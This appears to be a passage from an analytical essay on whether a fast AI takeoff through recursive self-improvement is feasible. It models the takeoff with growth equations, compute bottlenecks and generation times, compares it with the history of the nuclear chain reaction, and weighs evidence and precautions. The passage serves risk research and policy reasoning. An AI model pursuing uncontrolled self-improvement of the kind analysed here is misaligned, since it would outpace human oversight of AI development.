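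The effect is easy to calculate. Let F again be the claim that a fast takeoff is feasible, with a probability of 0.3 to begin with. Let v be the probability that, if F is true, people would already have seen AI progress accelerate by its own efforts. Assume for simplicity that they would see no such acceleration if F were false. After they have looked and seen none, Bayes' theorem gives

P(F | none seen) = 0.3 × (1 − v) / [0.3 × (1 − v) + 0.7].

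| Chance that acceleration would be visible by now if F is true (v) | Probability of F after seeing none |
|---|---|
| 5% | 29% |
| 50% | 18% |
| 90% | 4% |

The same observation can barely change the probability or almost settle the question, depending on the date by which the acceleration should have appeared. Anyone who uses the observation as evidence has to state that date.

Brewer thinks scientists should sometimes treat missing evidence as evidence even when they had little chance of finding any, because this makes them investigate why it is missing. That is a sensible way to choose research questions, but it doesn't raise v.

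### Rising costs and smooth curves

El Louadi (2025), in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, draws a much stronger conclusion from the missing acceleration. He writes that two trends are "fundamentally refuting" the mechanism behind an intelligence explosion. First, yearly spending on AI research and development grew from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. Second, AI performance improved smoothly as developers used more computing power, with no sudden change in the trend.

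The falling gains on MMLU are poor evidence that AI progress is slowing, because scores can't exceed 100%. A student whose mark rises from 60 to 90 in one year can't gain another 30 points the next year, however much they learn.

A worse problem with El Louadi's chart of smooth progress is that its main line shows predicted performance rather than test results. He calculated the predictions by applying a published formula to the growth in computing power used for training, so the line has to be smooth if that growth is smooth. It would look the same if AI had started finding better algorithms at ten times the old rate, so it can't rule out such a speedup.

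Even with perfect data, v would have been low. El Louadi reports that human researchers made every major advance in AI design from 2023 to 2025, and that people chose the goals and the training data. If so, AI was not yet doing the work that is supposed to drive an explosion. Someone who expected a fast takeoff in the 2030s and someone who thought it infeasible would both have predicted rising costs and steady progress for 2025.

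His better evidence comes from experiments in self-improvement, which he says brought modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off. If those systems had been capable of a strong self-improvement loop, the experiments would probably have revealed it. They count against the view that the AI of 2025 could already improve itself without limit, and the absence of a takeoff by then counts against forecasts of one by that date. The experiments are much weaker evidence about later systems, and data on acceleration since 2025 should be weighed separately.

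El Louadi concedes in his conclusion that the lack of a bend in the trends "doesn't rule out future acceleration", and he asks scholars to give a near-term catastrophe a low probability until better evidence appears. This view is defensible, but it contradicts his claim that the trends refute the mechanism, because a refutation would rule out future acceleration by that mechanism.

### A small chance of a large loss

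What to believe about a takeoff and what to do about it are separate questions. A homeowner who buys fire insurance isn't predicting a fire. A precaution is worth taking if

p × f × L > C,

where p is the probability of the disaster, f is the fraction of that risk the precaution removes, L is the loss if the disaster happens, and C is the cost of the precaution, including any benefits it delays.

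In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) makes this kind of argument about the danger that AI kills everyone. US government agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety policy. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the American economy produces per person in a year.

How much to spend also depends on how well the spending works. Jones supposes that if everyone spent 1% more on reducing the risk, it would fall by at least 0.01% of its size, which gives an effectiveness of 0.01. He values the rest of an average American's life at about 180 years of consumption. Multiplying these by a 1% risk gives

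0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%,

so it could be right to spend around 1.8% of GDP, even without counting future generations. For comparison, he says that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic in response to a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%, though he doesn't claim that this was the ideal amount.

The 1% and the 0.01 are both assumptions. Jones calls 1% a reasonable benchmark but admits that estimates of the risk are uncertain. In his model, spending is not worthwhile if the risk is low and money does little to reduce it. He also found in earlier work that if AI lowers death rates, it can be worth accepting fairly large risks to get it. Anyone weighing a precaution that delays medical advances therefore has to count the people who would die in the meantime.

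Someone can think a fast takeoff is probably infeasible and still support precautions against one. Suppose they think there is a 5% chance that a fast takeoff is feasible, a 50% chance that it happens if it is feasible, and a 10% chance that it kills everyone if it happens. The combined probability is 0.25%, an expected loss of $25,000 per person if a life is valued at $10 million. A reporting rule that removed a hundredth of this risk would be worth $250 per person, or about $85 billion across the United States. If the rule cost $1 billion, its benefit would be far greater than its cost.

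### Any imaginable threat

The obvious objection to acting on an unproven possibility is that the same reasoning would justify acting against any danger someone can imagine. When a third person asked Dubhashi whether a small probability of superintelligence might still deserve attention, he answered sarcastically that he also ignored the non-zero probability that a black hole at CERN would destroy the world.

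As long as the loss has a limit, a very small probability doesn't justify much spending. If we put a risk of one in a billion into Jones's formula instead of 1%, the justified spending falls from 1.8% of GDP to about $50,000 for the whole United States. The difficulty comes when someone makes the loss larger to compensate, for example by counting trillions of people who might live in the future.

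Philosophers discuss this problem through Bostrom's story Pascal's Mugging, which *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger* (Hiller and Hasan, 2023) retells. A mugger with no weapon asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to come back the next day with more money. Pascal puts the chance of that at one in a thousand, so the mugger promises two thousand times what the wallet holds. The mugger can name a reward big enough to outweigh Pascal's estimate, however low it is. The firm in Hanson's hockey-stick story made a similar pitch to its investors.

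Hiller and Hasan reply that there could be many muggers. For all Pascal knows, someone else will reward him just as generously for keeping his wallet. If he has no more reason to believe in one reward than in the other, they cancel out.

The same reply applies to takeoff. A limit on AI research might prevent a catastrophe, or it might cause one by leaving the field to a more reckless developer. If the only support for either possibility is that nobody has ruled it out, the calculation gives no reason to act. We would need evidence to favour one over the other.

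That evidence doesn't have to make the probability large. *The Pascal's Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, a 2009 post by Yudkowsky, warns against dismissing a gamble just because the prize is big. According to a summary in *[SEQ RERUN] The Pascal’s Wager Fallacy Fallacy*, a large payoff doesn't make its probability small or guarantee that other possibilities cancel it out. *Most small probabilities aren't Pascalian* uses voting as an example. A voter's chance of deciding a big election may be one in a million, but we can estimate it from the number of voters and the closeness of the race, and voting can be reasonable because the result affects so many people.

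Häggström similarly noted that two physicists, Giddings and Mangano, had given strong arguments that a disastrous black hole at CERN was very unlikely, while Dubhashi had only a hunch that superintelligence was very unlikely. This is a good reply to Dubhashi's comparison, but the lack of a safety analysis doesn't make a disaster likely.

Lawmakers and courts have had to decide how much evidence a precaution needs. Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* quotes a 1998 statement that people should take precautions against a threat even if science has not fully established cause and effect, and that whoever proposes the risky activity should bear the burden of proof. This rule covers who must justify their conduct, not what to believe. *Precautionary Principle* reports that a European court, ruling in 2002 on a case brought by the drug company Pfizer, also required some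 evidence of risk. It didn't demand conclusive proof of danger, but it rejected any measure that rests on a "purely hypothetical approach to the risk". By that standard, measurements of how much progress AI research produces could help to justify a precaution against a fast takeoff, but the fact that nobody has ruled one out could not.

### What "we can't rule it out" can justify

"We can't rule it out" is a good answer to someone who is certain that a fast takeoff won't happen, and a reason to assign it some probability. But it is consistent with a probability of 30% or of one in a billion, which call for very different policies. So it can't support a forecast or a claim of feasibility, or justify an expensive precaution.

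Possibility alone doesn't justify even a research project, because nobody could study everything that hasn't been ruled out. A fast takeoff deserves study ahead of most other unproven possibilities because developers already use AI in AI research, so people can measure how much each improvement helps with the next.

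## What conditions would make self-improvement fast?

Suppose an AI company has automated all of its research and can't get any more chips. Better software lets the same chips do more research, which leads to better software. Whether this loop speeds up or dies away depends on how much harder each improvement is to find than the last. Economists already had models of this problem, and people can use them to replace the word "achievable" with numbers, which may be high enough for the loop to speed up or too low.

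A software intelligence explosion is one that would happen on a fixed stock of chips. Chan and colleagues focus on this kind because a company can use a better program in its own research almost immediately, whereas better hardware usually takes years to manufacture and install.

### The basic model

Let S be the level of the software, meaning how much research the AI can do with a given amount of computing power. When S doubles, the same chips can do the work of twice as many AI researchers. Let I be the total research effort that has gone into the software so far. In units where both start at 1, the model is

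S = I^r

dI/dt = c × S.

The exponent r, the returns to software research, is the number of times S doubles each time I doubles. At r = 2, doubling all the research ever done would double S twice, making the software four times as efficient. At r = 0.5, doubling S once would take four times as much research. In the second equation, the speed of research is proportional to S because AI does all the work on a fixed stock of chips. The constant c sets the speed at the start.

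This model specifies the function f that Yudkowsky left open in his 2008 equation, dy/dt = f(y). Combining its two equations gives dS/dt = rc × S^(2 − 1/r), so the percentage growth rate of S is proportional to S^(1 − 1/r). If r is below 1, that exponent is negative and the percentage growth rate falls as the software improves. If r is 1, the exponent is zero and growth is exponential. If r is above 1, the percentage growth rate keeps rising and S reaches infinity on a definite date (a finite-time singularity).

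Counting doublings gives the same result with less algebra. To double S, the AI has to multiply I by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last. But the AI workforce has also doubled, so each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the last. At r = 1, the research required and the workforce both double, so each doubling takes as long as the last.

Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* derives the same threshold from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 2 − 1/r, so his values of r aren't comparable with these, although his threshold is also 1.

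### How long ten doublings take

Ten doublings would make the software 1,024 times as efficient. Suppose this is enough to take an AI from human level to far superhuman, and that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times | 87 months | 321 months |
| 1 | the same | 6 months | 60 months |
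| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 2 months | 38 months |
| 3 | 0.63 times | 3 days | 16 months |

If the first doubling takes six months and r = 1.2, progress accelerates from the first day, and the equations give infinitely good software after 55 months. But the ten doublings take more than three years, so this wouldn't be a fast takeoff. r would have to be about 1.6 for all ten to fit into two years.

The time for the first doubling matters just as much. If it took two months instead of six, every figure in the last column would be a third as large. Ten doublings at r = 1 would then take 20 months, which is a fast takeoff without any acceleration. Even at r = 0.7, where each doubling takes longer than the last, ten doublings would fit into two years if the first took 13 days. So r > 1 is neither necessary nor sufficient for a fast takeoff, although people often treat it as decisive.

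*Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025), focuses on r. A follow-up by Davidson and Houlden, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, also includes the initial speed-up when AI takes over the research and the distance to the limits of software. That distance determines how big the explosion can get, even when it makes little difference to how long it lasts. At r = 3, six doublings take 15 months and make the software 64 times as efficient, while ten take 16 months and make it 1,024 times as efficient.

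Real software has some limit, so the infinities in the model won't occur. Ord doubts that anyone working on these models takes the infinities literally. He compares the curves to exponential growth, which can describe a population very well until overcrowding sets in. A model with a singularity could likewise be accurate over many doublings and then fail. The dispute is about whether the model stays accurate for long enough to produce far superhuman AI.

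### A thousand copies in one laboratory

Kirk-Giannini and Davidson also make the basic model's assumption that twice as many AI researchers get twice as much done. Large research teams usually lose some output to duplicated work and coordination, which Ord calls the "stepping-on-toes effect". He distinguishes this from the "fishing-out effect", in which good ideas get harder to find.

Jones's model has a separate number for each:

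growth rate of S = θ × S^(−β) × E^λ.

Here E is the research effort at a given moment, and θ is a constant. A higher β means that ideas get harder to find more quickly, and a lower λ means that researchers get in one another's way more. The returns to research are r = λ/β, and the simpler equation S = I^r is the case where λ = 1.

Suppose λ is 0.5, so that doubling the pace of discovery takes four times as many researchers. If r is still 3, ten doublings take 26 months instead of 16, which is just too long for a fast takeoff. At r = 1.2 they take 47 months instead of 38, but at r = 0.7 they take 128 months instead of 321. For a given r, crowding brings the total closer to the 60 months of steady exponential growth, because a lower λ with the same r implies a lower β, which means that the difficulty of finding ideas rises more slowly.

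This makes it hard to calculate the speed of a takeoff from historical data. When research effort and software both grow at steady rates, the ratio of the two rates gives r but not λ. Two people could agree on r and on how long the first doubling will take, and still disagree by ten months about when the tenth will end.

### When experiments need computers

AI research takes computing power as well as thinking, because researchers test ideas by training models. The company in this example can't buy more computing power. Epoch AI warns that the basic model overstates the case for an explosion unless better software substantially reduces the computing power that experiments need.

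How much limited computing power would slow self-improvement depends on whether better thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If research labour becomes 1% more expensive relative to computing power, a laboratory that minimises its costs will raise its ratio of computing power to labour by σ percent. The laboratory can easily replace one with the other when σ is above 1, but when σ is below 1, each is of limited use without the other, like bicycle frames and wheels.

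There are reasonable arguments for both. Researchers with more time to think can choose their experiments more carefully and try out ideas on small models first. But at some point somebody has to find out whether the idea works in a large model, and no amount of thinking replaces that test. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, worked out what each view implies for AI that fully substitutes for human researchers on a fixed stock of chips:

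- If σ is above 1, the condition for explosive growth is r > 1, as in the basic model.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of research effort must exceed 1. With a share of one half, r has to be above 2.
- If σ is below 1, more AI researchers can't keep an explosion going. Growth explodes only if new ideas make further ideas so much easier to find that a fixed team of human researchers would set off an explosion too.

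Whitfill and Wu find the extra requirement in the last case fairly implausible. AI would not be needed to explain an explosion if a human team of constant size could cause one.

However, these conditions concern what happens as software improves forever, and a fast takeoff needs only a limited improvement. Take σ = 0.5. If K is the computing power for experiments, L is labour and γ is the initial share of research effort due to computing power, effective research effort is

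F = 1 / (γ/K + (1 − γ)/L),

with K and L both starting at 1. However large L becomes, F can't exceed K/γ. The table shows how long ten doublings take when r = 3 and the first doubling takes six months.

| Initial share due to computing power (γ) | Most that extra AI labour can speed up research | Ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 129 months |
| 10% | 10 times | 42 months |
| 1% | 100 times | 19 months |
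| 0% | no limit | 16 months |

In the first row, the need for experiments lengthens the takeoff from 16 months to almost eleven years. In the third row, it hardly matters, because the software becomes a thousand times as efficient before the shortage of computing power slows the work much. Both rows have the same σ, and neither has a singularity. So showing that σ is below 1 rules out endless acceleration on fixed chips, but might not rule out a fast takeoff.

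Whitfill and Wu also consider a version in which progress depends on how many experiments a laboratory can run at close to the size of its largest models. Better algorithms make each experiment more powerful, but they make the largest training run more powerful by the same proportion, so the number of near-frontier experiments doesn't increase. If these experiments and labour are poor substitutes, the AI researchers soon run out of useful work.

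AI researchers might get around this by learning more from small experiments. If a laboratory can predict how a full-size model will behave from one a thousandth the size, it can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu treat this advantage as fixed, and on that assumption it doesn't affect whether an explosion occurs. But if AI kept finding ways to learn from smaller and smaller models, the maximum speed of research would keep rising. Whether AI could do that can't be worked out by algebra, and the data Whitfill and Wu collected support opposite conclusions under the two versions of their model.

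### The length of each round

In the basic model, every improvement helps with the next one immediately. In practice, developers have to train, test and deploy a new system before it can contribute, so improvement comes in steps. Ord calls the time for one full round the generation time, and it has a surprisingly large effect on the mathematics.

If a company completes a round of self-improvement every three months, only four rounds fit into a year. Each round makes a finite improvement, so the software can't become infinitely good by the end of the year. Ord proves that a singularity occurs exactly when two conditions hold: the rounds shorten quickly enough for infinitely many to fit into a finite time, and the improvements add up to infinity.

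Suppose the first round of self-improvement takes three months and each later round takes half as long as the one before. Infinitely many rounds then fit into six months, and a singularity occurs even if each round adds only one unit of ability. Suppose instead that the second round takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, the fourth a quarter, and so on. These times also shrink toward zero, but their sum grows without limit, so no singularity occurs, however large the gains per round become.

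Eth and Davidson considered how generation times might fall. An AI might find changes to its design and training that let developers train and run the next generation slightly faster, and that generation might do the same. According to Ord, they don't suggest that anyone could repeat this indefinitely. He expects training time to reach some minimum and thinks developers are highly unlikely to be able to bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero.

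That makes a mathematical singularity much harder to get than in the basic model. It does much less to prevent a fast takeoff. The next table shows this by adding a fixed generation time to the r = 3 example. In every case, research starts at the same speed, and the AI researchers use the old software until each round ends.

| Generation time | Time to pass ten doublings |
|---|---|
| None (the basic model) | 16 months |
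| 1 month | 19 months |
| 3 months | 24 months |
| 6 months | 30 months |

With three-month rounds, the takeoff falls on the two-year boundary, but only if the software improves 29-fold in the eighth round alone. When a company can't shorten its rounds, growth can keep accelerating only through larger improvements in each round, and a model fitted to small improvements is a poor guide to whether a 29-fold improvement is feasible.

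If each round instead improves the software by 10%, ten doublings take 73 rounds. That is about 18 years with three-month rounds and 17 months with one-week rounds. Growth is exponential at a constant rate in both cases, but only the second is a fast takeoff. So anyone who thinks a fast takeoff is feasible should be able to say how long a round will take and how much it will improve the software.

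Some self-improvement loops are already very short. Ord notes that an AI can redesign its scaffold, the program that organises its work, in seconds. Designing a better pretraining process takes months, and designing a successor to the machines that print today's advanced chips can take decades. He thinks the very short loops would soon run out of gains if nothing else changed, because each covers only a small part of what makes an AI good at research. Redesigning the scaffold, for example, doesn't change the underlying model.

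In the explosion Ord considers plausible, progress starts out exponential, at a rate set by the speed of human research. As AI takes over the work, rounds of improvement get shorter and the growth rate climbs. It levels off at a much higher rate when the rounds can't get any shorter, and progress finally slows as the software approaches its limits. This explosion has no singularity, but it could still be dangerous. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade's worth of progress every year.

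### Other things that could hold up the loop

The basic model leaves out most of what an AI company does apart from research on algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues put some of it back. For AI progress to accelerate with no growth in outside inputs, they require

r × a × b > 1,

where a is the percentage by which research effort rises when AI becomes 1% more capable, and b is the percentage by which AI becomes more capable when its algorithms become 1% more efficient. In the basic model, a × b is 1, so only r matters. But suppose r is 1.2 and a 1% gain in efficiency leads to only 0.8% more research effort. The product is 0.96, and the acceleration dies away.

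Many bottlenecks would reduce a or b. AI might lack good taste in problems, so that people still have to choose which research to pursue and more capable AI adds little until somebody hires more people. Better algorithms might help little without better training data. The company might also lack the computing power to run all the AI researchers it could use.

The product can also start above 1 and fall later. In one of the models in Cunningham and colleagues, an AI improves some of the algorithms that go into training but not others. If each group accounts for half the cost of training and the AI cuts the cost of its half by a factor of 100, the total falls by slightly less than half, and further improvements to the same algorithms save almost nothing. Some algorithms also have little room for improvement. Low-level chip code that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can only become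 twice as fast. The result is a "growth spurt", which would look like the beginning of an explosion if measured early on.

Software progress may also depend on growing computers in a way that the basic model hides. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain in efficiency might come from a handful of innovations that work better at larger training scales. Cunningham and colleagues give an extreme example in which capability is

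C = min(A, T) × T,

where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is the computing power for training. With T at 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising A further to 1,000 achieves nothing until the company gets more chips. If real algorithms are like this, a company with fixed hardware could make brilliant discoveries and have no immediate use for them.

The past doesn't show that algorithms have to suit large computers. Developers may have favoured such algorithms because they expected to have larger computers. A company that knew it couldn't get more chips would have a good reason to look for different algorithms, and nobody knows how many it would find.

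The same Epoch AI analysis suggests that most software progress might come from better data rather than better algorithms. That would make a takeoff harder if AI has to wait for people or laboratories to produce the data. The need for data would matter less in fields such as programming, where AI can generate problems and check its own answers.

Some complications could speed up the loop. More capable AI earns more money, which can pay for chips and data, so a real company's hardware wouldn't stay fixed. Epoch AI points out that the basic model is conservative in assuming fixed hardware, since a growing stock of chips could make growth accelerate even where progress from software alone would slow down. But new chips take time to make, so this effect would contribute more to a two-year takeoff than to a two-month one.

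### More researchers or better ones?

S measures how much research a chip can do, so the equations don't imply that software 1,024 times as efficient would be far superhuman. That was an assumption in the examples so far. A company with such software could run a thousand times as many AI researchers of the original ability. Ord says such a model describes an "efficiency explosion", or more exactly a "labour explosion", and that an actual intelligence explosion remains to be modelled.

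He thinks the model may still be useful as a lower bound. An AI that can make itself cheaper to run can also work on making itself smarter, and it would presumably choose whichever helped most. This is a reason to expect more than a crowd of identical researchers, but it doesn't show how much smarter the AIs would become, and there is no agreed unit for measuring that.

The choice of unit can even create a singularity. Suppose an AI answers 90% of the questions on some test correctly, then 99%, then 99.9%. The average number of questions between mistakes goes from 10 to 100 to 1,000, and it becomes infinite if accuracy reaches 100%. In Ord's terms, this singularity is a property of the measure. The AI has only reached the point where it passes the test every time, and it might still be unable to learn a new job.

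Cunningham and colleagues raise a related problem. They distinguish "narrow" capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from "broad" ones, which matter in the rest of the economy. Only the narrow ones have to improve for the loop to continue. AI could therefore improve quickly at optimising code and proving theorems, where a computer can check the results, but slowly at running a hospital. This acceleration would satisfy the equations, but whether it counted as a fast takeoff would depend on whether the narrow capabilities eventually led to broad ones, for example if the AI discovered a way to learn new tasks from very little data.

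### From a model to a claim about the world

A growth model shows what follows from its assumptions. If r is 3, the first doubling takes six months, and nothing else holds up the research, then ten doublings take 16 months. That conditional would still be true if the actual value of r were 0.7. So concluding that an explosion is achievable because one occurs at some parameter values repeats the earlier mistake of treating what is possible as feasible.

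*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls the evidence on returns to software research inconclusive. It concludes that returns high enough for hyperbolic growth remain plausible and that people should prepare for them, which stays within what the models support. According to a summary of *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, existing claims about a software intelligence explosion rest on weak data and misspecified models, and well-chosen experiments would be the best way to make progress.

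Even a perfect measurement of r would cover only software that already exists, while a takeoff depends on the returns over the next ten doublings. Ord shows that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the returns curve, no measurement over a limited range can confirm or rule out a singularity. He still counts high returns as evidence for an explosion and low returns as evidence against one.

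The models make it possible to replace "a fast takeoff is achievable" with a claim specific enough to be false. For example, once AI has automated a leading laboratory's research, the laboratory could double the efficiency of its software within six months on its existing chips. Over the next nine doublings, r would stay at 1.7 or higher, experiments would not hold the work back, and each round would take days. On the basic model, the ten doublings would then take about 23 months. The further claim that the resulting AI would be far superhuman, and not just very cheap to run, needs its own evidence.

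## What evidence would show that a fast takeoff is feasible or infeasible?

In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction, in which a neutron breaks up a nucleus, releasing more neutrons that break up more nuclei. No known law ruled this out, but nobody knew of an element that would do it. Physicists settled the question within ten years, in steps that people can compare with the evidence on AI takeoff.

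### How physicists settled the chain reaction

Szilard looked for a suitable element for years. In his reminiscences in *The Intellectual Migration*, he recalls that his last candidate, indium, turned out not to split. On December 21, 1938, he wrote to the British Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he couldn't make the process work. That same month, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann discovered that uranium splits. According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, he wrote that the discovery revived "all the hopes and fears" he had felt in 1934 and 1935. His failures had been good evidence against the elements he tested, but only weak evidence that no other element would work.

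A chain reaction in uranium requires the splitting nuclei to release neutrons. Enrico Fermi's first response to the idea was "Nuts!", and when Isidor Rabi pressed him, he put the chance at 10%. Rabi answered that 10% is not remote "if it means that we may die of it". *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, retells the exchange for readers worried about AI. Evidence that a chain reaction was feasible came from the experiment that followed, not from this exchange. Szilard borrowed $2,000 to rent a gram of radium, and on March 3, 1939, he and Walter Zinn saw the neutrons in a single afternoon. If they had seen none, hardly anyone would have kept believing that a uranium chain reaction was possible.

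Szilard, Fermi and Herbert Anderson then tested uranium in water and found that the uranium emitted more neutrons than it absorbed. They believed this system would sustain a chain reaction until another physicist, George Placzek, pointed out that the water absorbs neutrons too. Suppose uranium emits 1.5 neutrons for each one it absorbs, but the water absorbs 40% of all the neutrons. Each neutron leads to only 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 more, and the reaction dies out. Using less water doesn't solve the problem, because the uranium then absorbs more neutrons without splitting. An AI company could make the same mistake if it found that AI saves its researchers a lot of time and concluded that self-improvement will sustain itself, without counting the losses elsewhere in the loop.

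Szilard's calculations of July 1939 suggested that graphite was a promising material for a nuclear chain reaction, and the Chicago pile of 1942 proved that such a reaction was feasible. The pile's multiplication factor was only just above 1, but that was enough because a neutron in the thousandth generation behaves just like one in the first, and the uranium around it has hardly changed. Each generation of self-improving AI, by contrast, is a different system working on problems that earlier generations failed to solve. Success in one generation is therefore much weaker evidence that the next will succeed.

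### Why the atmosphere didn't catch fire

Physicists also concluded that one feared runaway process was infeasible. Edward Teller had worried that an atomic bomb might start a runaway fusion reaction in the air. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* reports that Hans Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin later set out a fuller argument against the possibility in a 1946 report that stayed classified until 1973.

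For each temperature, they compared the energy that reactions between nitrogen nuclei could produce with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. The reaction could spread only if the gains exceeded the losses. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with one another, so they assumed a very high rate to exaggerate the danger. The losses were still greater at every temperature, though the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at the highest temperatures, according to the report's summary, which Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes.

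They wrote that the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and that there was a distant chance that air could burn in some way they hadn't modelled. In an article for the public, Bethe (1946) called the concern "very well taken" and said that it needed detailed examination.

A single path would show that a given takeoff is feasible, but an argument for infeasibility has to cover every path that fits the stated deadline and resources. Similarly, building one working pile was enough to show that a chain reaction was feasible, but the argument that a bomb could not ignite the atmosphere had to cover every temperature a bomb could reach. That argument succeeded because physics put a ceiling on the energy gains. Nobody has found a useful ceiling on how much a new idea can improve an AI. Jürgen Schmidhuber, who has worked on self-improving AI for more than three decades,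 told Der Spiegel that the only limits are the speed of light and the available computing power. Those limits are real, but the speed of light is far too high a limit to rule out a two-year takeoff, and nobody knows how much an AI could do with the computing power that exists.

### Consistent with what we know

The philosopher Gregor Betz, who has written about climate prediction, distinguishes possibilities that nobody has refuted from possibilities that someone has shown to be consistent with our background knowledge. All ten values for the far-off digit of pi are possibilities of the first kind, but nobody could show that a wrong value is consistent with arithmetic. Under Betz's stricter standard, we therefore can't call something possible just because nobody has refuted it.

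To show that a fast takeoff is feasible, someone has to describe a whole path and check that its parts fit together. Two assumptions can each be consistent with the evidence and still conflict. For example, someone might estimate the returns to software research from years when companies were buying more and more chips, then apply that estimate to a company that can't buy any. If the high returns depended on the new chips, the scenario is inconsistent.

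A path that is consistent with everything we know may still be infeasible because of something we don't know. Szilard's graphite system was consistent with what he knew in July 1939, but it would have failed if graphite had absorbed many more neutrons than he expected.

The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed a method, which he calls exploratory engineering, for showing that a machine is feasible before anyone can build it. An engineer describes the machine in enough detail to calculate whether it would work, relies only on established physics, and leaves large safety margins wherever the details are uncertain. Drexler used the method to argue that molecular machines could build products with atomic precision. The chemist Richard Smalley objected that chemistry doesn't allow that kind of control, and in 2006 a committee of the US National Research Council concluded that nobody could yet reliably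 predict how well such machines would perform.

Exploratory engineering might show that a finished machine would work, but feasibility also requires a way to build it. The method is especially hard to apply to a takeoff. It relies on calculating a machine's performance from its design, and nobody can calculate from a training plan how good the resulting AI will be at research. The later AI systems in a takeoff don't even have plans yet, because earlier systems are supposed to invent them. Engineers could still use the method on parts of a takeoff, for instance to calculate the minimum time a given set of chips would need to finish a training run.

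### Evidence for feasibility

In the most direct test, a company would hold its chips and research staff constant, let its AI systems go through several rounds of self-improvement, and measure how long each doubling of software efficiency takes. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* lists three conditions for a runaway loop: AI must keep producing improved AI, each new model must bring a bigger improvement than the last, and friction must not build up. The second condition is stricter than a fast takeoff requires, since equal improvements in very quick rounds could also be enough.

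Progress during the freeze might come from the staff learning, or from the AI working through a list of easy fixes, rather than from the AI getting better at improving itself. The company could check by giving the original AI and the third-generation AI the same software to improve, with the same chips and the same deadline. If they did equally well, then in the first three rounds the AI would have been like Yudkowsky's optimizing compiler, which makes itself faster without getting any better at finding improvements.

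The company would also have to check that the gains carry over to new tasks. An AI that has trained on fifty research problems may get much better at those fifty without getting better at others. The test should use problems that the AI hasn't seen and a scoring system that it can't change. It should also include work outside AI research because, as Cunningham and colleagues note, the capabilities that improve algorithms could improve quickly while broader ones improve slowly.

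Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives a reason to measure two kinds of progress in AI research. The paper defines capability as the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency as how much research a chip produces on those tasks. Tadepalli finds it implausible that any number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Most growth models nevertheless treat a large enough group of weak researchers as equal to one brilliant researcher.

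Suppose a human team produces one unit of research, and extra work on one task is a poor substitute for work on another (an elasticity of 0.5). If AI can do only half of the tasks, Tadepalli's formula gives at most four units, however cheap the AI becomes, because people still have to do the other half. If AI can do 99% of the tasks but a company's chips can run only enough AI to match the human team's labour, output is just two units. A company that reported only that its AI had become far cheaper, or only that it could do far more of the tasks, would therefore not have shown that its research loop can take off.

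The rounds should also not get much longer, measured by the time per doubling rather than the time between new models, since a company could release a model every month by making each one a smaller improvement. Three doublings in a row that each took two months, with chips and staff held fixed, would be better evidence for feasibility than any growth model. But a thousandfold improvement takes ten doublings, so seven would still be untested.

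### Evidence against feasibility

Reliable measurements of returns below 1 would count against a software intelligence explosion. The measurements would be reliable if their whole range of uncertainty were below 1, they held in several areas of AI research, and they covered the complete loop, including losses. To show that a fast takeoff is infeasible, researchers would also have to show that the first doublings are slow, because a takeoff can be fast without accelerating.

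If self-improvement stalls in an experiment, how strongly that counts against the feasibility of a fast takeoff depends on the cause. *Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that current self-improvement "consistently saturates" and describes two separate causes. AI models can't reliably judge whether a change to themselves is an improvement, and training on AI-generated text can degrade a model even when nothing is wrong with its design. Developers might fix the first problem by giving the AI better tests. A stall that better tests would cure is weak evidence, just as Szilard's failure with indium was weak evidence about other elements. A stall that continued after developers had fixed both problems would be much stronger evidence that a fast takeoff is infeasible.

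If algorithmic progress depended strictly on computing power, that would be another serious obstacle to a takeoff on a fixed supply of chips. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, describes research in which the algorithmic improvements that helped most at large scale also took the most computing power to find and validate. If every important improvement were like this, a company that couldn't get more chips would soon run out of improvements it had the computing power to find.

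However, better software also lets the same chips run more experiments. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed level of ability, each doubling of software efficiency allows twice as many experiments as well as twice as much thinking, and the shortage of chips may never stop the loop. This advantage disappears if experiments have to be run close to the largest scale, so sceptics have to show that smaller experiments are not enough.

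### A claimed proof

A proof that self-improvement must fail would be worth more than any number of stalled experiments, provided that its assumptions fit the systems people build. Zenil (2026), in *On the Limits of Self-Improving in Large Language Models*, offers one for language models that learn from their own output. Each new model in the argument trains on a mixture:

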